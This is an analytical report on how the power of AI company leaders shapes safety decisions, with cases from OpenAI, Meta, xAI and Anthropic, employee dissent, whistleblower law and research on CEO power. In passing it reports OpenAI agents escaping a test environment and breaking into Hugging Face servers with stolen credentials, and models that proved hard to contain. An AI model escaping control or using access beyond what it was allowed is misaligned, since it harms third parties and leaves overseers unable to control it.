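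Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process," though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the testing team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and this wasn't the best way to do it. His team had held practice runs, lined up human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

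The fallback plan was a good idea because it let the testers report bad news without making the company miss its launch date. It would have helped with an ambiguous result only if the leaders were willing to treat it as alarming.

A short schedule also makes a clean result less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers take eight weeks on average to discover a particular dangerous ability, with the same chance of finding it in every week of looking. They have about a 12% chance of finding it within one week and a 96% chance within six months. If a committee initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability, a truthful report that testers found nothing in one week should lower its estimate only to 18%. The same report after six months should lower it to about 1%. Extra testers can make up for some of the lost time, though not for abilities that take long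 experience with a model to find.

Some dangers can realistically take eight weeks to find. TechBriefly (2025), a second-hand account of reporting from that April, says testers had six months to examine GPT-4 and found some worrying abilities only after two months. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said the company was now giving them "just days" for evaluations that would normally take months. OpenAI said automation had made its testing faster. But less than a year before these complaints, it had promised to allow more time for testing after GPT-4o.

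There is strong evidence that OpenAI compressed the GPT-4o tests, since a company representative confirmed it, but only weak evidence that this changed the decision. Employees expected the model to pass, and OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts had helped assess its risks. The *Post*'s sources objected to the process but didn't claim that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release. Outsiders don't know whether the advisory group would have asked for more time if it had thought the date could move.

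### The computing power promised to superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, to be spent over four years. Researchers need computing power to train models and run experiments on them. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work and reported that it never received close to that share. The team's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far smaller, and executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips.

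Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose 100 units is a year's use of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the team was supposed to get 20% every year, it would receive 80 units over four years. If the 20% was a total to be spread over the four years, it would receive only 20. OpenAI could provide those 20 units at 5% a year, or it could give 1% a year for three years and 17% in the fourth. On the second schedule, the company could provide almost nothing until the summer of 2026 without falling behind. The team lasted ten months, and because the pledge had no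 yearly minimum, the team had nothing to cite when an executive turned down a request.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They favored rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Later that summer Altman said OpenAI was still committed to spending at least 20% of its computing resources on safety across the whole company. That category is broader than the one in the original announcement and would let OpenAI count work that the superalignment team never did.

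It is well established that the team received far less than it expected, but the reason and Altman's part in it are less certain. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. They might have been guessing what Altman wanted, or they might have thought that other projects deserved the scarce chips more. Murati seems to have cared about safety, since by her own account she had made sure that a model went through a review when Altman said it didn't need one.

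Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. By then Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips, had stopped working at the company. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's resources depended more on Sutskever's relationship with the other leaders than on a public promise. The leaders' refusals also affected later safety decisions, to an extent nobody can measure, because the team couldn't warn a committee about problems it lacked the computing power to investigate.

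### What Zuckerberg wanted from Meta's chatbots

Meta released AI companions, chatbots designed for personal and sometimes romantic conversation, in early 2024. Two years later, New Mexico's attorney general filed internal messages about them in a lawsuit over children's safety. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that, according to these messages, Mark Zuckerberg had approved letting minors use companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. He wrote none of the messages, so they contain only other people's accounts of his views.

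According to a longer version of the report, Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), an employee relayed in February 2024 that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and didn't want adults to have romances with chatbots that played minors. A summary of a meeting that month recorded that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to talk about choice and "non-censorship." In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could turn the chatbots off, but the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

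Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents. He said that even this selection clearly showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to younger users and that adults shouldn't be able to create underage romantic ones. The messages support him on those two points, but he didn't address the parental controls.

The message about parental controls could mean that Zuckerberg heard the safety staff's proposal and rejected it. It could also mean that he said something vaguer, which the AI group presented as a decision because it suited them. Either way, the staff who wanted the controls would have met the same resistance unless one of them asked him directly, as Murati asked Jason Kwon.

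Zuckerberg's relayed views left much for other people to decide. He opposed censorship as well as explicit conversations with younger teenagers, but many conversations are romantic without being explicit. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's official guidelines had called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Meta said the document had been in error and that the company was changing its policies. Whoever wrote the rule might have been guessing where Zuckerberg would draw the line, but the messages don't show that anyone reasoned this way.

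Not everyone at Meta deferred. Its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote in January 2024 that creating underage romantic chatbots for adults was not advisable or defensible, and the global safety head agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether sexual conversations with teenagers were really what Meta wanted its companions to be known for.

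Messages written at the time are better evidence than the memories of anonymous former staff, but an opponent in a lawsuit chose these. The trial didn't settle Zuckerberg's role in the chatbots either. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The violations concerned what Meta had told young people about the risks of its platforms, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In August the judge found that harmful use extended to sexualized conversations with the chatbots, and his order included oversight of the chatbots. DW reported that Meta has pledged to appeal. Meta had already withdrawn the companions from teenagers in January while it built a new version.

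In August 2026, a former Meta executive in charge of responsible innovation testified that Zuckerberg had shut out her views on the harm that cosmetic surgery filters do to teenagers. She also said that Meta's employees were generally well intentioned about safety, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*.

### Musk's complaints about restrictions on Grok

Elon Musk has been more open about what he wants. In late December 2025, users of his social network X discovered they could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

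According to a single unnamed source in Gold's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Musk told xAI staff at a meeting a few weeks before the scandal that he was very unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. The source added that Musk had disliked "over-censoring" for a long time. Three people from xAI's small safety team announced their departures around the time of the meeting. Another source told Gold that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk himself. If so, upward distortion doesn't explain what happened, because the warnings reached him.

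*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. They described a chief executive who practically lived at the office and promoted a new metric, "user active seconds," in meeting after meeting. For most of 2025, only two or three people at xAI worked on preventing major harms, compared with dozens at rivals. X's safety staff repeatedly warned management that users could make illegal images, but had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. xAI at first told its staff to skip sexual material when labeling data, but by that summer it let them label it.

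A former xAI employee said in an interview relayed by The Decoder that people survived there by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Of all the accounts, this one comes closest to describing deference directly, but it is one unnamed person's view of a former employer.

xAI answered Gold with an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies" and didn't respond to Siddiqui and colleagues. Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok, that it would refuse illegal requests, and that xAI would fix the problem immediately if someone hacked a prompt to get around this. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, as CP24's *Elon Musk's Grok can no longer undress images of real people* (2026) reported. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make such images in the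 separate Grok app. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff.

The reporting is consistent about Musk's general attitude but includes much less detail on how it affected the image tool. Nobody has described him ordering staff to remove a particular safeguard. Staff may have weakened the safeguards because he complained, or they may never have built them because the team had three people and a popular feature to ship.

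At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI that April, Musk testified that he had warned "anyone and everyone" about the dangers of AI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He could sincerely fear that AI will kill everyone and still regard limits on images as censorship. An employee trying to predict his reaction to a new restriction would learn more from the meeting about the image generator than from his views on human extinction.

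xAI also provides a smaller and clearer example. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said the company had removed the instruction at once and that Musk "was not involved at any point," Fortune (2025) reported. If that is right, an employee protected the founder's reputation without being asked. Babuschkin worked for Musk and had a reason to clear him, however, and the employee hasn't publicly explained the change. Users caught it only because xAI lets them read Grok's instructions. Nobody outside could have noticed a similar guess in an unpublished test report.

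### Moving safety under research at OpenAI

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

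When separate executives run research and safety, a serious disagreement between them has to go to a superior, and there will probably be emails about it. An executive in charge of both can settle it without discussing it with anyone. If she decides not to delay a model for a test, nobody has overruled the safety team, and the Safety Advisory Group may never learn of the disagreement. Her decision might also be better than the one two rivals would have reached. She can order researchers to fix a problem that a separate head of safety could only complain about, and she can give safety work some of the computing power that the superalignment team failed to get. Altman and Brockman argued for something like this in 2024, when they called for "harmony of safety and capabilities."

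The merger is well documented, but there is little evidence so far of how it has affected safety decisions. It left in place the advisory group and the directors' right to halt a release, and it hasn't always kept research leaders from choosing caution. In September, while defending OpenAI's safety record after hacks by its AI agents, Chen told *MIT Technology Review* that the company had paused its latest training run, according to a summary by Newsroom America.

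Brockman's influence as president has also caused friction. In November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* described him as heading for a showdown over AI safety. It reported that in August he had told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was ending after eight months. Safety staff who disagree with Brockman will have noticed that he can remove an executive, even though this removal wasn't a safety decision. On its own, the episode is weak evidence that he has changed the outcome of any review.

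OpenAI's employees don't always give way to its founders. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages. Its account begins on June 1, when Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post on AI policy for employees. The dispute was over politics rather than a test result, and employees may find it easier to organize around a public statement than around a confidential risk assessment. But the episode shows that the employees' power, which helped Altman return in 2023, can also work against a founder.

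### Leaders who want more caution

A leader's preference can also delay a release. In November 2026, for example, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Demis Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly made it a condition that nobody would use their technology for military purposes. But in February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new Google principles that no longer ruled out AI for weapons.

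Staff can defer to a cautious leader just as they can to an impatient one. If Anthropic's testers know that Amodei is worried about a model, they may describe an ambiguous result as more alarming than they think it is. This would probably harm the public less than understating a risk would, but an unnecessary delay could hold back useful medical research, and a committee that hears exaggerated warnings may stop believing them.

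It would be unfair to rank developers by how many stories have come out about their leaders. The evidence about OpenAI, Meta and xAI comes largely from lawsuits and from people who left. If each episode of pressure had a 10% chance of becoming public, a developer with five episodes would still have a 59% chance of keeping all of them private. If an outsider finds no such story about Anthropic or Google DeepMind, its leader may interfere less, its staff may be more loyal, or it may be that nobody has sued it and obtained its messages.

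### Orders, overrides and deference

In most of these cases, leaders openly used authority they had. In the table, "order" means a leader's own decision about something she had the right to decide.

| Case | Best description on present evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's launch date | Order | Evidence that the advisory group wanted more time but didn't ask |
| Superalignment's computing power | Order | Evidence that executives refused because of a guess about Altman's wishes |
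| Parental controls at Meta | Override, if the employee's message is accurate | Evidence that Zuckerberg never made the decision |
| Limits on Grok's image tool | Unclear | Evidence that Musk gave an instruction, or that staff acted on his complaints without one |
| Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump | Probably deference | Evidence that Musk asked for it |
| OpenAI's merger of safety and research | Order | Evidence that safety staff now raise fewer objections |
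| Anthropic's pause | Order, toward caution | Evidence that staff overstated the danger to please Amodei |

The only probable case of deference concerns one line of instructions to a chatbot. Orders and refusals may be easier to find, since people who act on what they expect a leader to want leave little trace. This is a reason to be unsure how common deference is, but it doesn't justify assuming that deference explains the other cases.

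The classification also affects which remedy a company should choose. OpenAI's employees complained openly about the GPT-4o schedule, but the tests still took place in a single week. Encouraging them to speak up more would have changed little unless someone who could move the launch date was willing to do so. A minimum testing period that the chief executive couldn't waive would have helped them more.

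## What happens to employees who object

Employees who are thinking about objecting to a launch have to guess what will happen to them if they do. They usually have little evidence, because companies don't publish how they treat people who raise concerns. One unexplained dismissal can therefore change many employees' guesses, even if it had nothing to do with dissent.

### How one dismissal can silence other people

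Using invented numbers, suppose the weapons tester who wants three more weeks thinks his request has a 10% chance of success and values the delay at 30 points. Asking is then worth 3 points to him on average, before counting the risk to his job. If he values his job at 200 points, he will ask only if he believes the chance of losing it for asking is below 1.5%.

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that his company punishes people who object, and that a company like that would fire him 5% of the time. His overall risk is 1%, so he is willing to speak up. Before he does, the company dismisses a safety researcher without explanation. He considers this three times as likely at a company that punishes objectors as at a tolerant one, so his estimate that he works for the punishing kind rises from 20% to 43%. His risk rises to about 2.1%, and he keeps quiet. Hundreds of colleagues may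 reason the same way, even though the researcher may have been dismissed for an unrelated reason, such as theft.

If the company had shown everyone that the dismissed employee had stolen laptops, the tester's estimate would have stayed near 20%. But employers often can't fully explain a dismissal, because the facts are private or the case may end up in court.

Employees also keep quiet when they expect objecting to achieve nothing. If the tester gave his request a 5% chance of success, he could expect to gain only 1.5 points from making it and to lose 2, even at the original 1% risk. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the New York City Council in October 2026 about his attempt to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. He had sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of proposed terms and ways to oversee the work. He said the company signed the deal before its senior policy staff had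 finished reviewing his proposals, according to Stan's *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (2026). Google had declined to comment before the hearing, The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Turner's former colleagues could conclude from his experience that such an effort is a waste of time, even if nobody punished him.

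### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable," so that people can spot trouble by reading a model's written reasoning. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

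Outsiders immediately began guessing why OpenAI had fired the three researchers. On October 1, Common Dreams published *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), in which a campaigner accused Sam Altman of firing the people hired to keep the public safe. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that an internal investigation found the three had mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organization.

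On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They said they had followed the company's norms at the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone at OpenAI had to guess where the line was. They worried that the dismissals, and what people were saying about them, had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

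Each of them gave a different account:

- Korbak had dealt with METR during an investigation without precedent, while OpenAI was still developing its internal policies. He tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

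They also denied leaking information to The Information for an article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

OpenAI said the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," which it called a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It didn't describe the violations. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, without giving him details, and that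 talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

### What outsiders can and cannot settle

OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the rules were still changing. Both could be right. A company can have a clear written rule against sharing sensitive documents and still let staff ignore it for months because an urgent investigation depends on openness. An employee who follows that practice then has no protection when the company starts enforcing the rule.

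An outsider would need the policies with their dates and a record of what each researcher shared to judge whether OpenAI treated the three fairly. The most useful evidence would be how the company treated other employees who sent similar material to METR. If they kept their jobs, the explanation about policy would look weaker. The directors on the Safety and Security Committee are much better placed than the public to ask for these records.

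There is no good public evidence about Altman's part in the dismissals. In their letter, the researchers don't accuse him of ordering them. They also don't say they opposed a particular launch, so the case isn't a clear example of a company punishing dissent. It could still increase deference, because an employee who suspects that Altman approved the dismissals may become more careful not to displease him, whether or not he approved them.

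OpenAI has a serious argument for strictness. Details of a model's design or a security breach can help competitors and attackers. If staff share them with outsiders whenever they think it's justified, the company will probably show test results to fewer people, which would leave its reviewers knowing less. But a strict rule protects this information better when employees know what it forbids. OpenAI gave one public explanation for three quite different dismissals, and remaining employees can't tell from it whether to email METR less, stay out of an executive's inbox, or avoid upsetting the leadership. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations, which would help even if all three dismissals were justified.

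Earlier in 2026, KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive after she opposed a planned release of AI erotica. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexually discriminating against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false." Outsiders can't tell which account is true in this case either. Two disputed cases are likely to worry employees more than one would, though neither proves that OpenAI retaliates.

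Former employees once had a more definite reason to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, but it has no similar way to undo what employees concluded from the October dismissals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, told Fortune in August 2024 that people trying to publish research on the risks of highly advanced AI faced a "chilling effect." OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune.

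### Employees acting together

A company can replace three researchers more easily than several hundred. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Even if the company had decided to fire three signatories at random, each would have faced a risk of less than 0.8%, below the weapons tester's limit of 1.5%. A large group is also more likely to get what it wants.

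OpenAI's staff used this power against its president, Greg Brockman, in 2026. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that campaigned against candidates who favored stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, 2026). Many of his employees disagreed with him. In August, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' own political donations were more in line with Anthropic's.

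Lovely, writing for Semafor, credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down. Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction," according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). The victory was partial, since he had already given the first half, and he may also have had other reasons, such as the bad publicity. Still, employees opposed one of the most powerful people at OpenAI on something he cared about enough to promise $50 million. News of his retreat and of the three dismissals came out in the same week.

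Employee pressure doesn't always favor safety. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, although the board hadn't told them what it objected to. In 2026 they opposed a founder who was paying to defeat supporters of regulation. They got roughly what they wanted both times, first a popular leader and then a less hostile political stance. Most employees of an AI developer also own equity, which could lose value in a long delay. A threat to quit over an unsafe launch would therefore cost many of them money, while the threat to follow Altman in 2023 was partly a way to protect their equity.

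Staff opinion seems to have since moved toward caution. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

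Six days later Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause releases of new advanced models. His employees may have persuaded him, or he may have reached the same conclusion from the same tests. He had already argued in September that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Only evidence that he had planned to release the models before staff objected would show that their pressure changed his decision.

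Worried employees who resign also weaken the opposition inside the company. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the most likely to complain if they stay. If 30 people in a safety department of 100 are very worried and 20 of them resign, the share of worried staff falls from 30% to 12.5%. The department's reports may then become more reassuring even though the models are no safer.

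Employees may become easier to replace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, testified in October 2026 that AI was writing most of the code at these companies. A chief executive has less to fear from a walkout if machines can do more of the work.

### Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He announced this on X, where he described unsafe development practices, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mills's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he told Axios a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, and that he gave up his equity to leave. Most people with a mortgage would find it hard to give up their equity, even if they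 agreed with him completely.

On October 5 he testified voluntarily before the New York City Council. He described companies with a startup mindset of moving fast and fixing things later, which he thought suited a photo-sharing app but not AI. He also said staff no longer checked AI-written code very carefully. He thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and could become extinct.

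Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. He appeared on a panel with representatives of OpenAI, Google and Meta, who emphasized their commitment to safety and the benefits people already get from AI, as ABC News reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). That general answer did not settle Coxon's claim about unchecked code, which could be tested by comparing how many AI-written changes a person reviewed before and after the practice he described began.

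A month before the hearing, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). This was his own view, not a company statement, but he evidently didn't expect to lose his job for writing it under his own name. That is some evidence against a climate of fear at Anthropic, though a junior engineer might not feel as secure.

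Coxon criticized the industry's speed and carelessness, and much of what he described might be legal. He didn't allege that anyone at Anthropic had deferred to Amodei.

### Company channels for reporting

Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible noncompliance with the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation, to investigate, and to have the officer report substantial cases to the board. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors instead. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. It describes the governance commitments in its current policy as similar.

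The channel is weak for complaints about a launch, because the officer who receives them and the chief executive are the two people who approve launches. An employee who thinks they both ignored a warning would have to classify his complaint as one about the officer to get it to a director. He would also have to identify a rule they had broken, and the policy does not prohibit reading a warning and then making a poor decision.

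OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under its Preparedness Framework, employees can use the company's published Raising Concerns Policy to report possible violations or problems with how the company carries out the framework. Those problems need not involve broken rules, so OpenAI's channel is somewhat wider on paper. After the October dismissals, its staff may wonder how safe it is to use.

### What the law protects

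California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier model developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting certain information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports.

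The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This could get a warning past several layers of management, but a quarterly deadline doesn't help someone who objects six days before a launch.

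If an employee sues and shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. This rule is strong in court but does less for colleagues who see the dismissal, since they will decide whether to speak up long before a judge rules.

| What the employee wants to report | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|
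| The company launched a model without a safeguard its framework requires | Yes, because large developers must follow their published frameworks |
| Strong evidence that a model could soon help cause mass deaths | Yes, even if the company has broken no rule |
| An ambiguous weapons test and too little time to repeat it | Uncertain, and probably not if the danger is still speculative |
| A committee approved a launch because it thought the chief executive wanted one | Not by itself |

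The weapons tester would have little legal protection. He wants three more weeks because he doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. If the framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk, launching on Monday doesn't break any promise. California's older whistleblower law wouldn't help him much either, because it protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law.

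The protection also depends on what the developer has promised. Employees can report a company for breaking a specific commitment, but they have little to report if its framework is vague. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge to hold back dangerous models. It may have had good reasons, but the withdrawal also removed a possible violation that its staff could have reported under SB 53.

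SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include outside experts or journalists, so an employee who takes a concern to either can't rely on the law for protection. This is true even if an outside group such as METR would understand a test result better than the attorney general's office. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

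A bill before the New York City Council, sponsored by its speaker, Julie Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties that AI companies pay after reported violations. This payment could compensate someone who, like Coxon, gives up equity to speak out, but only if the company has broken a law and the city collects the money.

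## Chief executive power and corporate risk-taking

When staff withhold objections and directors defer, a decision meant for several people depends on one person's judgment. Researchers have compared hundreds of companies at a time to find out whether powerful chief executives generally take more risks.

### What a second opinion is worth

Much of this research starts from the work of the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. In papers published in 1986 and 1991, they modeled groups whose members sometimes make honest mistakes. A group that requires several members to approve a project accepts fewer bad projects, because those members would all have to make the same mistake, but it also accepts fewer good ones.

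Suppose three reviewers must all approve a release, and each would wrongly approve a dangerous model 20% of the time. If they decide independently, all three will approve it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If two of them copy the first, the figure rises to 20%, even though the file still has three signatures.

Reviewers who decide independently also block more safe releases. If each reviewer blocks a safe release 10% of the time, three independent reviewers will together block 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of safe releases. In the middle row of the table, the second and third reviewers each copy the first reviewer's decision half the time and otherwise decide for themselves.

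| How the other two reviewers decide | Dangerous releases approved | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 27% |
| By copying the first reviewer half the time | 7.2% | 19% |
| By always copying the first reviewer | 20% | 10% |

Whether independent review is worth the extra safe releases it blocks depends on how harmful a dangerous release would be. Suppose one proposed release in 20 is dangerous. Out of 1,000 proposals, reviewers who always copy would let through ten dangerous models and block 95 safe ones. Independent reviewers would let through fewer than one dangerous model but block 257 safe ones. That is about 17 more safe releases blocked for each additional dangerous one stopped, which is well worth it to prevent an epidemic but not to prevent an embarrassing chatbot.

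The calculation assumes that reviewers who don't defer to the chief executive make independent errors. But three reviewers who read the same flawed test report may all make the same mistake, even if none of them defers.

In ordinary business too, a plan that only one executive believes in will probably be voted down, whether it would have made or lost a fortune. Companies where one person decides should therefore have both more big successes and more disasters.

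### Founders and volatile returns

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested this prediction on 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They took the companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, leaving out banks and utilities. Of Finkelstein's four sources of power, they concentrated on position. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he

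- had founded the company
- was the only executive on its board
- was both chairman and president, or chairman of a company with no president or chief operating officer.

For a simple comparison, they added up the three measures and compared the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives to the fifth with the least powerful, 69 companies in each group. They calculated each company's average monthly return over the period, adjusted for movements in the whole market. These averages had a standard deviation of 1.4% in the high-power group and 0.7% in the low-power group. The high-power group included both the best and the worst performers.

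This gap could have other causes. For example, young companies are more likely to have both a founder in charge and a volatile share price. Adams and colleagues predicted each company's monthly return from the market's return and measured how far the actual return was above or below the prediction. They then checked whether these differences were larger under powerful chief executives, after allowing for industry, size, age, debt and several other company characteristics.

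The average miss was 6.5 percentage points. Having a founder as chief executive added 1.2 points, or about 18.5%. Having a chief executive who was the only executive on the board added about 4.6%, and the extra titles made no clear difference. Founder-led companies' returns also varied about 22% more over time.

The effect was strong in industries where managers have a lot of freedom, such as industrial machinery, and almost absent where they have little, such as oil and coal products. AI developers probably belong in the first group, since their leaders have wide discretion over what to build and when to release it.

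Volatility might also lead to power, such as when a board in trouble hands control to one person. Adams and colleagues found little sign of this. Extreme returns tended to follow the chief executive becoming the only executive on the board, but didn't lead to such changes. Because a dead founder can't be chief executive, they also estimated the founder effect from differences in whether founders had died and how many there had been, and it became larger. This method is imperfect because companies with dead founders may differ from others in ways that adjusting for age doesn't remove.

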